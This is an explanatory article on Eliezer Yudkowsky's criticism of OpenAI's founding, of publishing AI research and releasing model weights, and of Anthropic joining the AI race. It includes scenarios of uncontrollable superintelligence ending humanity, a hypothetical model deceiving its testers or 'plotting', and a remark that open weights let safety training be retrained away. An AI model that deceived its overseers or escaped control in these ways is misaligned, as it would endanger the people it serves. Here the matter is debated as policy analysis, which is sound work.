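# Eliezer Yudkowsky's criticism of OpenAI, Anthropic and the race between AI labs

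## Why did Yudkowsky object to the founding of OpenAI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American decision theorist and writer who has argued for more than two decades that powerful artificial intelligence could, and probably will, kill everyone. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and in 2009 he founded the community blog LessWrong. TIME's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023) counts him among the founders of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably do what their makers intend.

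His criticism of AI companies rests on the premise that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, by which he means a system that beats any human, and human civilisation as a whole, at every cognitive task. Today's developers train AI by adjusting enormous tables of numbers that nobody can read, and he thinks this gives them no dependable way to choose what goals the resulting AI will have. He also doubts that they can learn by trial and error. In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky* he argues that an AI smart enough to be truly dangerous will differ meaningfully from the weaker ones its makers practised on, so people should expect the first critical attempt to go badly. He thinks nobody would survive that failure to try again.

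If alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky thinks, everybody dies no matter who builds superhuman AI. "It doesn't matter who gets it first," he said in 2023 on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast. If alignment is easier than he thinks, much of his case against OpenAI weakens, and several of the replies to him assume that it is.

### From Puerto Rico to the launch

In the first days of January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, brought AI builders together with economists, lawyers and ethicists for a long weekend in San Juan, Puerto Rico. To encourage candid talk, the organisers admitted no journalists and shared nobody's remarks without permission, according to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). Elon Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, attended. So did all three founders of DeepMind,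 the London AI laboratory that Google had bought a year earlier, as a LessWrong post, *Slides online from The Future of AI*, reported soon afterwards. The participant list in the institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) also includes some of the people most afraid of AI, among them a MIRI researcher and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had come out the year before.

On 25 May Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a non-profit set up so that the technology would belong to the world. Musk replied two hours later that this was probably worth a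 conversation. The emails are compiled in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* and became public largely because the two men later went to court.

A month later, Altman had a fuller plan. The group would build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", a distributed future that seemed safest to him. Safety would be a first-class requirement. Five people, including Altman and Musk, would govern the technology and continue to discuss which work to open-source and which to hold back.

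OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015. Fortune (2015) quoted the founders' promise that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work", as papers, blog posts or code, and that OpenAI would share any patents. The founders wanted AI to be an extension of individual human wills and to spread broadly and evenly, but copies of their statement differ on whether safety should limit that spread. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), posted for the Future of Life Institute on launch day, has "as is possible safely", while the wording that critics quoted within the week ends at "as possible".

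The founders were less cautious in interviews. Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quotes at length from one with the journalist Steven Levy. Musk told Levy that many AIs were probably better than a few. Altman expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence, and said that it would be open source and usable by everyone. When Levy asked whether that would also empower a Dr. Evil, Altman answered that most people are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would do the same. He feared a single AI far more powerful than anything else, with nothing to counteract it.

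### Openness as a defence against the wrong danger

Yudkowsky thinks Altman's answer addresses a problem humanity would be lucky to have. Altman and Musk were asking who would get to use the AI, but Yudkowsky's premise implies that nobody would. Musk had compared building AI to "summoning the demon". On Bankless, Yudkowsky called the image inaccurate but used it to argue that Musk's remedy amounted to putting a summoning circle in every household.

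The argument can be put as a dilemma. If nobody has solved alignment when the first very powerful system arrives, each copy is as uncontrollable as the original, and sharing it widely only lets more people set off the catastrophe, including the least careful. Altman's crowd of good AIs cannot restrain the bad one, because nobody yet knows how to make a good one. If somebody has solved alignment by then, humanity has already got through the difficult part by some means other than sharing copies.

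Yudkowsky would be wary of sharing even then. The kind of alignment technique he can imagine involves running an AI under careful limits, so that it never uses all its cognitive power on a task. Anyone who obtains a copy can remove those limits. He expects the same problem with any AI powerful enough to prevent other people from building a dangerous one.

The dilemma is weaker on the side where alignment is solved. Solving alignment does not settle who owns the AI, and once an AI does what its owner wants, it matters a great deal who the owner is. Musk and Altman feared that one company would have sole possession of an obedient superintelligence. That fear was coherent, so Yudkowsky's complaint has to be that loss of control comes first and is far more likely, and that openness makes it worse.

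Yudkowsky's two statements describing the launch are recollections, from 2021 and 2023. The best source for the argument as a critic made it at the time is an essay that Alexander, a blogger in the LessWrong community, published six days after the launch. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who will test an AI for as long as it takes to be sure of it, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race because skipping the tests saves years. The hope had been that the best researchers would see the stakes and join Dr. Good, giving him an advantage. But if Dr. Good puts his work on the internet, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on while Dr. Good is still testing.

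Alexander said he would weep for joy to learn that Dr. Evil could use a superintelligence at all, because that would mean somebody had worked out how to control one.

Alexander's objection was more conditional than Yudkowsky's. He called openness a trade-off whose value depends on two unknowns, how difficult AI will be to control and whether it will go from far below human ability to far above it in a short time, which he and others call a hard takeoff. If progress is slow and control is easy, he granted, OpenAI's plan makes sense, because it stops anyone from exploiting sole possession of AI. If there is a hard takeoff and control is difficult, the plan leads to disaster, and ordinary people have useful AIs of their own for hardly any time. He then considered the monopolies the founders might fear and found none bad enough to justify the gamble. People had once feared Microsoft's dominance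 too, but competitors overtook it, and governments break up companies that grow too strong. Even a world ruled by Google's co-founder Larry Page seemed to him a much smaller evil than extinction.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin who had been in Puerto Rico, replied to Alexander in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, disputing the idea of a hard takeoff. He argued that intelligence depends on knowledge as well as computing resources, and that an AI can only gain knowledge as fast as its interactions with the world allow. Early human-level systems would therefore be hard to hide, and governments could find and stop a Dr. Amoral, with other AIs helping in the search. This is a fair reply to the fear of a secret project, but a weaker one to the fear of a Dr. Amoral who works in public, with investors and his government's blessing,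 and the companies Yudkowsky criticises are of that kind. People who worried about AI safety also disagreed with each other. A post published by the Future of Life Institute the following year called the fear of concentrated power justified, set it beside the fear of misuse, and argued for some compromise between openness and secrecy.

OpenAI's founders read Alexander's essay. On 2 January 2016 a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court papers sent Musk the link, warning that open-sourcing AI might increase the risk to the world, and Musk forwarded it to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and leading scientist at OpenAI, replied the same morning in an email that also appears in the *OpenAI Email Archives*. He summarised the argument accurately and accepted much of it. As OpenAI got closer to building AI, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the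 "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was fine not to share the science. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied only "Yup".

This was not a sudden change of mind. OpenAI (2024), a post written against Musk's lawsuit, includes a November 2015 email in which Altman planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. In an early public mission statement, OpenAI also said that in the long term it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns.

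These documents count against part of Yudkowsky's account. He told Bankless that Musk chose openness because friends were calling him a Luddite, but he was guessing at Musk's motives, and the emails mostly show fear of Google and a need to hire. The image of a summoning circle in every household fits the launch interviews but describes the private plan poorly. Sutskever's plan is still open to Yudkowsky and Alexander's criticism, however. It works only if OpenAI can tell when it is getting close to building AI, and a hard takeoff would give little warning. And while the plan protects against an unscrupulous outsider with a lot of hardware, it doesn't address whether OpenAI could control its own AI.

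### The lost cooperation

Yudkowsky's other objection, that OpenAI's launch damaged cooperation, would apply even to a laboratory that published nothing. In a 2021 argument on Twitter (now X) about the social status of billionaires, he wrote that the launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival" and that there had been a "nascent spirit of cooperation" before it. He added that nobody involved in the launch had done anything else as important in their lives, and that the net impact of each person's life was their share of the harm, "plus a rounding error".

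He told the story at more length on Bankless two years later. Musk had come to a conference about the risk of AI disaster, which Yudkowsky does not name, though the year and the attendees fit the one in Puerto Rico. Yudkowsky remembered thinking that this might be the moment when powerful people noticed the problem and humanity began to act as if it cared. Instead, the result was OpenAI, which he called "fairly nearly the worst possible way of doing anything". He said he did his crying then, late at night, and afterwards went back to work.

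Even if the first laboratory to succeed would kill everyone, whichever it was, founding OpenAI added to the danger because competition leaves laboratories less time for safety. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a 2017 essay on LessWrong, explains how. DeepMind had a comfortable lead before OpenAI existed, and a laboratory with such a lead can stop and check its work when it suspects that it is close to something dangerous. That is harder with a close rival. Each team trusts itself more than it trusts the other, so each has a reason to cut corners on safety to get there first, and each hurries more when it sees the other hurrying.

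The founders' correspondence supports some of this and shows that OpenAI was competing with DeepMind from its first day. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, had hoped that OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group and shift the discussion towards humanity winning, whichever company did the work. But on launch day Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone OpenAI had hired, and that its people were cornering researchers at a conference. Altman proposed raising each salary by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. By February 2016 Musk was writing that DeepMind caused him "extreme mental stress".

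It is harder to show that there was much cooperation to lose. The conference had produced goodwill, an open letter and a list of research priorities, none of which obliged a laboratory to slow down. Alexander, writing within a week of OpenAI's launch, already thought that cooperation had failed. People in the field had given him the impression that competition was heating up and that several teams were rushing ahead faster than anyone had expected. To him, OpenAI looked like a desperate move by Dr. Good, who saw no other way to keep up. Alexander was an outsider, but he was writing six years closer to the events than Yudkowsky was in his posts on X.

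When those posts set off a debate on LessWrong in October 2021, sceptics argued more generally that humanity barely manages to cooperate on nuclear weapons and carbon emissions, and that cooperating on AI is harder because it takes less capital, promises a larger strategic advantage and changes faster. Some who sided with Yudkowsky conceded that other laboratories would probably have appeared anyway, but argued that OpenAI brought the race forward and that two leading laboratories are much harder to coordinate than one. This seems the most defensible version of his claim, though it is weaker than saying that OpenAI's launch trashed humanity's chances.

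Altman wanted to start OpenAI because of DeepMind's monopoly. A lead helps only if the leader uses it to be more careful, and DeepMind belonged to Google, which had shareholders. Musk distrusted what he called DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Yudkowsky's premise gives him no grounds for trusting DeepMind either, since he thought it had no more idea how to align a superintelligence than anyone else. On his account, a single leader is better only because there are fewer people to persuade and more time to persuade them. How much that would have helped depends on whether anyone could have used the time to solve alignment. Yudkowsky had some hope of that in 2015. By 2022, according to TIME, he was putting the chance of human survival at 0%, and this later pessimism may have affected how he remembers the harm done by the launch.

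OpenAI also employed people who took the danger seriously. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei both attended a dinner in 2015 where Altman discussed the idea of a laboratory, and both later worked there. They also co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early research agenda for the field. Yudkowsky himself named Christiano on Bankless as the person who holds a coherent technical view opposed to his own. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a former housemate of Christiano's ranks him among the most careful thinkers on the subject, but could not see why safety research and a push for more powerful AI belonged in one organisation. The same researchers could perhaps have worked at DeepMind. Christiano and Amodei had both left OpenAI by the time of Yudkowsky's posts in 2021.

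### Whether closing OpenAI answered him

OpenAI became less open, much as Sutskever had said it should. It offered GPT-3, its 2020 large language model, as a paid service but did not release the trained weights. With GPT-4, in 2023, it also withheld the model's size and the details of its training. This partly met the complaint about openness, and Yudkowsky's wider case against publishing AI research would favour withholding more. The change plainly did not satisfy him, since he wrote the 2021 posts more than a year after OpenAI had begun to keep its best model closed. OpenAI was still building systems that he believed nobody could control, and it was still racing DeepMind.

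## Why does he oppose publishing AI research and releasing model weights?

In early September 2021, Yudkowsky took questions from invited guests, nearly all of them anonymous, in an online chat room. In the transcript, which MIRI later published, he explains why OpenAI's partial retreat from openness fell far short of what he wanted, and why he thought every AI lab should publish less.

Yudkowsky argues that publishing AI research speeds up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. He treats the time left before somebody builds one as a common resource, like a fishery. He thinks everybody needs it because aligning an AGI will take years, if it can be done at all. Researchers use up that time when they publish, because each result helps the whole field, but they gain status and higher salaries.

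Yudkowsky ranked five degrees of disclosure and said that each burns more time, and earns more prestige, than the one before. He gave only the order, but what competitors gain at each step is fairly clear. The lowest is a "quiet internal result", which gives outsiders nothing unless someone leaks it. When a laboratory announces and demonstrates the result, competitors learn that it can be done, so they can spend money on it with less fear of a dead end. From a paper they learn how to do it, although they still have to write the software and make it work. If the laboratory publishes the code, they still have to find the data and pay for the training. If it releases the model, they need only enough hardware to run it.

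By this measure, OpenAI retreated one step between GPT-3, whose methods it had described in a paper, and GPT-4. But the order of the steps doesn't necessarily match how much harm they do. A spectacular demonstration could draw more money and talent into the race than a dull paper published with all its code.

### From one laboratory to everyone

Yudkowsky then sketched how AGI would spread in a world much like 2021. He guessed that DeepMind would get it first. Another group would have its own about a year later, unless China, France or somebody else immediately stole the code and ran it with more computing power. If that group was Anthropic, the company that Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff had just founded, he could imagine it also choosing not to turn up its system's power. After about two years, the technology would start to reach Facebook's AI laboratory, home hobbyists, and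 intelligence agencies stealing copies from one another. "I don't see how the world fails to end past that point," he wrote.

He was picturing an AGI that becomes more capable when its owner adds computing power, and a long period in which nobody has aligned it well enough for people to survive if an owner adds much. Throughout that period, everyone who has a copy must refrain from doing so. In one of his examples, the Chinese, Russian and French intelligence services all steal the code. China and Russia sensibly decide not to run it, but France gives it to three French companies, and everybody dies.

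The risk of catastrophe rises with the number of holders. Suppose each holder independently has a one in ten chance of turning the system up too far. The risk is then 10% with one holder, about 34% with four and about 88% with twenty. Real holders would watch each other, so a near miss at one laboratory might make the rest more cautious, or fear of a rival might make them all hurry. Yudkowsky worried about the hurrying. He thought a builder who saw an arms race coming might push too fast and kill everyone before any thief could.

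Ilya Sutskever's plan for OpenAI was to share its research early and stop sharing as AGI came near. Yudkowsky thinks that by the time a system is obviously going to scale to AGI, almost everything needed to build it is already public. A lab that stops publishing in those last months protects only the last piece of the work, and he expected someone else to finish that piece in about three more months. Even a breakthrough in alignment would take longer than that to apply. To gain a useful lead, a lab would therefore have to start keeping its results secret years earlier, when they look harmless and its researchers most want to publish them.

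When a guest in the chat asked about stirring up public fear to slow every project down, Yudkowsky asked what the delay would be for, "if we all die at the end". The same objection applies to his case for secrecy. He admitted that persuading laboratories to keep their work secret would save nobody without technical progress on alignment, which he thought would take something like a miracle. He still favoured secrecy because, he argued, a miracle would be useless if a dozen groups already had the technology when it arrived, and a world that ends a year later is better than one that ends now. His argument should therefore appeal most to people who think alignment is hard but possible, since for someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky, secrecy offers only a small chance of survival.

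### What he wanted instead

Yudkowsky wanted DeepMind and other laboratories to let researchers keep a discovery unpublished without any penalty. He wanted them to still get credit for it internally, along with the pay, promotions and technical support that publication would have brought. This option would not change much if researchers lost goodwill by using it and were then passed over for promotion.

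He also did not think that a company could keep an idea secret just by not publishing it. If 150 employees know the idea, he argued, some of them will talk about it with outsiders over a beer. System administrators can reach the code and the models, and once a crisis visibly begins, people of doubtful loyalty will copy them. He proposed the need-to-know rule that other organisations apply to very sensitive data. Trusted researchers at DeepMind would form small, separate groups and keep their work from the rest of the company, reporting perhaps only to Demis Hassabis, its chief executive. He would have liked something similar with five people at Anthropic. He was warier of OpenAI, but said he would reconsider if it changed its name to "ClosedAI" and fired everyone who believed in the original mission.

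One guest found this less difficult than Yudkowsky did, because DeepMind and OpenAI already withheld some of their work. Promotion looks like the harder problem. A committee cannot easily reward work that most of its members aren't allowed to see, and a researcher who leaves has nothing to show the next employer.

Yudkowsky had asked for secrecy before. *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022), which he had drafted by 2017, describes what a project would need before anyone could trust it to build AGI. In the discussion below the essay, his colleague Rob Bensinger quotes MIRI's 2017 strategy summary, which lists "research closure" among the requirements, along with strong operational security, trustworthy command, a commitment to the common good and a heavy priority on alignment work. Such a project also needs a large enough lead to spend substantial time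 on safety. MIRI did not believe any existing project met all the conditions.

In 2017, then, Yudkowsky treated closure as one of several virtues that a single exemplary project should have, and a secretive project with bad leadership would have failed his test. By 2021 he wanted more closure across the whole field, including at DeepMind, whether or not a laboratory had the other virtues. This is a riskier request, because a careless company that keeps its methods secret slows its rivals down but also makes its carelessness harder for outsiders to detect.

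### Weights that nobody can recall

Open weights are the last step on his scale. Weights are the trained numbers that make up a model, and publishing them lets anyone download, run and alter it. A company that instead sells access over the internet can monitor customers and bar those who misuse the model, as TIME explained in its report on Meta's release of its largest Llama model in July 2024. A company that publishes the weights permanently loses both abilities because it cannot recall the copies. Anyone with a copy can also undo the model's safety training by retraining it to do what it previously refused.

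Even a limited release can become a public one. In 2023 Meta gave the first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but somebody leaked it on the message board 4chan and it spread across the internet. Longterm Wiki's *Meta's LLaMA Language Model Leaks Online, Raising Misuse Concerns* presents the leak as a case study in how hard it is to control a model after distributing it.

On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2023, shortly after GPT-4 came out, Yudkowsky strongly opposed open-sourcing the model because he thought it would use up the time humanity had left. He approved of OpenAI's refusal to disclose the model's architecture. He again suggested that the company rename itself Closed AI, this time adding that it should sell to businesses for use behind the scenes and keep the model away from consumers. He said that even if somebody else would release such a model eventually, that was no reason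 to do it first, and compared doing so to building more nuclear weapons because other countries might. He called open source a noble ideal, but the wrong one for powerful systems that are hard to control.

In 2021, before Meta and several Chinese companies became the best-known publishers of open weights, Yudkowsky named both Facebook and China as dangers. He said in the chat that if groups on the level of Facebook AI Research could deploy an AGI of the kind he pictured, "death is very automatic". When a guest proposed building powerful technology slowly, in steps that people could check, he replied that "China ends the world using code they stole from Deepmind" some fifty years before the slow method could work. He was partly wrong about which way the technology would flow, since the best open-weight models are now Chinese and their makers give them away.

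His later proposals rely on law more than on persuading laboratories. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, propose making it illegal to publish research into more powerful and efficient AI techniques, and putting all but very small collections of advanced chips under international monitoring. A draft international agreement that MIRI released the same year would also cap the scale of training and restrict research that could get around the cap. Both proposals are part of his call for a worldwide halt, and they would affect open weights indirectly, by preventing anyone from training the models that would be most dangerous to release.

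### What openness protects

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the best-known case for releasing model weights when he released that Llama model in 2024. According to Bender (2026), in *Zuckerberg Ate His Own Open-Source Manifesto*, Zuckerberg likened closed AI to the proprietary versions of the Unix operating system and argued that Meta would do no better than they had if only Meta used Llama. Jeffries, in *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*, adds that open software already runs phones, home routers and AI companies' own labs, and that wide use makes it safer and more stable.

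The comparison with software is weaker on safety than on usefulness. When a user finds a fault in an open-source program, somebody can usually read the code, correct it and release a new version. Wide use will also expose a model's faults, but nobody can read the weights well enough to be sure of a repair, and the old copies stay in circulation. In *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected less to that release than to the promise behind it. He would have accepted a policy of stopping releases at some more capable model, but he read Zuckerberg as intending to continue whatever the situation unless somebody prevented it.

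A better argument for openness is that it could limit the concentration of power. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten in mid-2026, Scott Alexander calls open weights the only way an AI can truly be its user's property. People who use closed models do so on terms that companies like OpenAI or Anthropic can change. If most work and decisions come to depend on AI, he thinks this could be the difference between free yeomen and corporate serfs. Yudkowsky answers that everyone will die before that can happen, but this persuades only people who already share his premise.

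However, people who download a model gain only limited power. They can use it without asking permission, but they gain no say in what the company trains next. Filan (2023) interviewed Elizabeth Seger, who had led a large report on the risks and benefits of sharing models, about questions including what it would mean to democratise AI.

Outside safety research also depends on access. Scientists need a model's weights to study what happens inside it, and those who don't work for an AI company mostly have to use open models. Yudkowsky has some reason to care about this, because he told Fridman that society should fund interpretability, which tries to work out what the numbers inside a model do. He thought it was one of the few areas where others can check whether a researcher has made progress. He also doubts that lessons from weak systems will hold for strong ones. If he is right, outsiders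 would need to study strong models too, so he couldn't easily argue that small, old ones are enough. A company can let vetted researchers study a closed model on its own computers, but the company then decides who examines it.

The most serious objection to Yudkowsky's partitions is that they could leave governments and voters unable to respond to a danger because they haven't heard of it. If a small team discovered that its system was deceiving the people who test it, the only person outside the team to hear of it might be the chief executive of a company that hopes to profit from the system.

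In 2021 this would have seemed a small loss to him, because he expected little good from public alarm and thought officials might treat it as a reason to build AGI first. By 2023 he told Fridman that a massive public outcry might redirect money and effort to better uses. People need evidence before they protest, and a frightening demonstration is among the best kinds. But by his own standard, it also leaves less time before AGI, because it shows competitors what is possible.

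The natural compromise is to publish the dangers and withhold the methods. MIRI has done something like this with its own thinking. It kept *Six Dimensions* unpublished for about five years, partly because the staff never produced a revision they liked. When Bensinger posted it, he said MIRI had come to think humanity's chances improve when people talk about the problem more candidly. Competitors gain little from an essay about how to run a project safely. The compromise is harder to keep when a company shows its model breaking into computers, because the demonstration helps competitors more.

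### How long a lead lasts now

Alexander estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open-weight ones, and says the gap has stayed near that for several years. If he is roughly right, capabilities now spread faster than in Yudkowsky's example, where a second laboratory needed about a year and hobbyists about two.

The comparison isn't exact, because Yudkowsky was talking about AGI, and companies may guard their strongest systems more closely than they guard today's. Meta's behaviour partly supports this. In July 2023 it made Llama 2 free for research and commercial use, after OpenAI had given up openness as "just not wise" (quoted in Confino, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source*). But by July 2025, Zuckerberg was writing that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced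 (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark without making its weights available to download. Siegler guesses that if Meta's next frontier model is as good as its rivals', Meta will keep that closed too and use it to train a lesser model for release.

Other companies have moved the opposite way, at least in public. In mid-2026 Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon, OpenAI, Meta and more than a hundred others signed an open letter in favour of open weights. Anthropic did not sign, but said it supported open models without dangerous capabilities. According to Alexander, the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

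Alexander has also changed his mind about part of the case against openness. He writes that when he and others objected to OpenAI's original plan, they assumed AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, allowing anyone with a copy to run a frontier laboratory. They did not know how much computing power training would take. Someone who downloads a model today can use it but cannot do much to improve it.

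This removes home hobbyists from Yudkowsky's list of people who could make a system more capable by adding computing power, but leaves large companies and governments on it. It also weakens the case for keeping ideas secret. Yudkowsky himself remarked in 2021 on how simple the designs of these systems had turned out to be, and how quickly the systems improved with more computing power. If the designs are simple and the hardware is scarce, a government that wants to slow AI down gains more by controlling chips than by stopping researchers from publishing, and the 2025 book calls for chip controls. Publication still matters, because a more efficient method lets people get the same results with fewer chips.

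Alexander is now neutral on open weights. If criminals use them for hacking or attempted bioterrorism, he expects the first serious harm to be limited and governments to act before anything much worse happens. He fears an AI takeover more, since a clever AI would give no such warning, but he thinks a six-month lead would give closed models time to help people prepare, if their makers had aligned them. Yudkowsky doesn't believe any lab will have done so. He thinks a closed lab would reach the lethal level first, so open models would hardly matter unless the leading labs stopped. In that case, anyone who wanted to continue could still use the published weights.

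## Does he think a safety-focused company such as Anthropic makes the race safer?

Yudkowsky thinks a safety-focused company such as Anthropic does not make the race safer. Anthropic is a hard case for him because it keeps its best models closed and employs many people who fear that AI will cause human extinction. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also worked on AI risk for years before founding it. Yudkowsky objects to the reasoning that led such people to the front of the race.

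### The case for joining, and his answers

Amodei (2026) set out that reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that the odds of disaster from building AI depend on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it, though people sometimes imagine that the odds are fixed, as in a roll of the dice. On this view, a company that chose well could lower the risk for everyone. Altman's 2015 email to Musk contained an earlier form of the same argument, with Google as the rival to beat.

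The argument first requires that nobody can stop AI. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. These mostly explain why he would not want a pause, and only the rivalry between states bears on whether one is possible.

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for TIME, Yudkowsky (2023) answered the fear of rivals by arguing that no one can own a superintelligence. If it would kill everyone in both America and China, both governments have the same reason to give it up, and he wanted America to show China that it is not seeking an advantage. This argument can persuade only governments that accept his premise. A government that put the risk at 10% and expected its rival to continue might still choose to race. Yudkowsky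 himself once thought a worldwide stop was out of reach, saying in the 2021 chat *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* that Earth was never going to coordinate well enough to shut down progress in computing.

Anthropic's case also requires that a careful builder be much safer than a careless one. Amodei says the danger of losing control of a model depends on how carefully a company trains it, how well the company can see what is happening inside it, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small".

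Yudkowsky thinks the companies don't know enough to build superintelligence safely, however careful they are. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a MIRI statement that he co-wrote, predicts human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's understanding or methods, and it makes no exception for conscientious researchers. In 2021 he argued that rivals would soon catch up with even a careful leader unless the leader's AI was powerful enough to stop them, and he thought nobody could align such a system in the time available.

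His 2025 book with Soares applies this to plans that AI companies had announced. OpenAI had proposed getting AI to do much of the alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI weak enough to trust probably couldn't solve alignment, and that one able to solve it would be too dangerous to trust. Musk hoped that an AI devoted to truth would keep humans around because they are interesting. Yudkowsky and Soares object that nobody knows how to give an AI that devotion, and that it would not need happy, living people to satisfy it. They see some value in tools for reading a model's internal workings, but argue that developers could use them to discover that a model is plotting and still not know how to build one that isn't.

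Their objection to OpenAI's plan is the most open to dispute, because AI might do much of the research in small pieces that people can check before any single system becomes clever enough to be dangerous. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who largely shares Yudkowsky's worry, grants Amodei in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he complains that Amodei asserts without argument that good practice and moderate caution will be enough.

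Finally, being at the front has to give a company influence over its competitors. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's good practices because they would otherwise lose staff and customers. When a recruit says that a practice drew them to Anthropic, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so.

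In autumn 2026, for example, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Reece (2026), in *Pacing the frontier*, quotes Altman's reply that OpenAI would do the same. The White House then recommended similar steps to the whole industry. But Amodei admits that the race to the top works best for the leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Yudkowsky sees the lost time as a large sacrifice for better practices. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's example draws other companies into the race to superintelligence as well as the race to good practice. Amodei says that a company in second place also has some of this influence, which weakens the case for leading.

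### A toy calculation

An example with invented numbers illustrates where the two men disagree. Suppose a careless company is certain to build superintelligence first if a careful one stays out of the race. If the careful company joins, it has a 30% chance of coming first, but it also speeds everybody up, and the lost time adds 3 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. Joining therefore lowers the overall risk by 30% of the difference between the two companies' risks, but also raises it by 3 points.

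| | Risk with the careless builder | Risk with the careful builder | Saved by joining | Cost of lost time | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is very hard | 95% | 91% | 1.2 points | 3 points | 1.8 points worse |
| Alignment is manageable | 40% | 15% | 7.5 points | 3 points | 4.5 points better |

With these odds, joining the race is worthwhile only if the careful company is at least ten points safer than its rival. Amodei clearly thinks the gap is larger than that. Yudkowsky thinks it is tiny, so he can believe that Anthropic's staff are sincere, and even that they are better than OpenAI's, and still want them out of the race.

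The race to the top strengthens the case for joining. If the careless company copied the careful one until both were equally safe, joining would save the full 4 points even when alignment is very hard, just enough to justify the lost time. To reject this argument, Yudkowsky has to say that the practices companies can copy from each other do very little to reduce the danger, or that the lost time does more harm than assumed here.

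He also has to think humanity has some chance of surviving, because joining the race would be harmless if everyone were certain to die whatever Anthropic did. Yudkowsky thinks that chance lies mostly in governments stopping everyone, an option the table leaves out. A company that makes the race look responsible could make a halt less likely, and one of his colleagues at MIRI has accused Anthropic of this. The colleague says the company reassures the public when it should be raising the alarm, and that Amodei has been the loudest chief executive in dismissing coordination with China. If Anthropic does make a halt less likely, the harm from joining could be much larger than 3 points, though nobody has a good way to measure it.

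### From coordination to a halt

Yudkowsky was friendlier to Anthropic in 2021, the year it was founded. He said in the *Discussion* that at least some leading people there and at DeepMind seemed to him the sort who would rather coordinate than destroy the world. He advised anyone who wanted to coordinate to consider joining forces with Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, or with whoever else was ahead and seemed to want the world to survive, and not to be too picky. Like Anthropic's case, this advice puts some hope in a well-meaning leader, but it supports helping the company already ahead, whereas Amodei and his colleagues had started another one.

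Yudkowsky did not think he could work within Anthropic. He wanted only a small closed team there, and Anthropic looked to him like "a package deal". He also doubted that the company had time for him, or much interest in research beyond making the same kind of network bigger.

In the same chat, Yudkowsky doubted that public alarm would help. A guest pointed out that public disapproval had probably slowed the genetic modification of humans by more than three months. Yudkowsky replied that the public's reaction had blocked good uses along with bad ones and driven the science into other countries. He thought fear was powerful but that nobody could control its effects.

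Yudkowsky then became even less hopeful about a technical solution. In a post on 1 April 2022, he announced, ostensibly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). He wrote that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve alignment, or even try very hard.

A year later, in the TIME article, he wrote that the six-month pause on the largest AI projects proposed in a recent open letter was far too little. He called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. It would apply to safety-focused companies in the same way as to any others. The one exception he might allow was for AI trained only on problems in biology. He also wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

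Yudkowsky had become more willing to appeal to the public. Friends had told him that when people outside the industry first heard that AI might kill everyone, they tended to say that perhaps nobody should build it. He found this saner than anything he had heard in twenty years of trying to persuade insiders. He didn't claim to have learned how to steer public fear. It seems more likely that he turned to the public because he had given up on the alternatives, which in 2021 had still included a few cautious laboratories working together.

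### The argument with Amodei in 2026

In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) warned against "doomerism", by which he meant both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. He wrote that some of the least sensible voices rose to the top in 2023 and 2024 and called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. He named nobody, but the dates and description fit Yudkowsky's TIME article.

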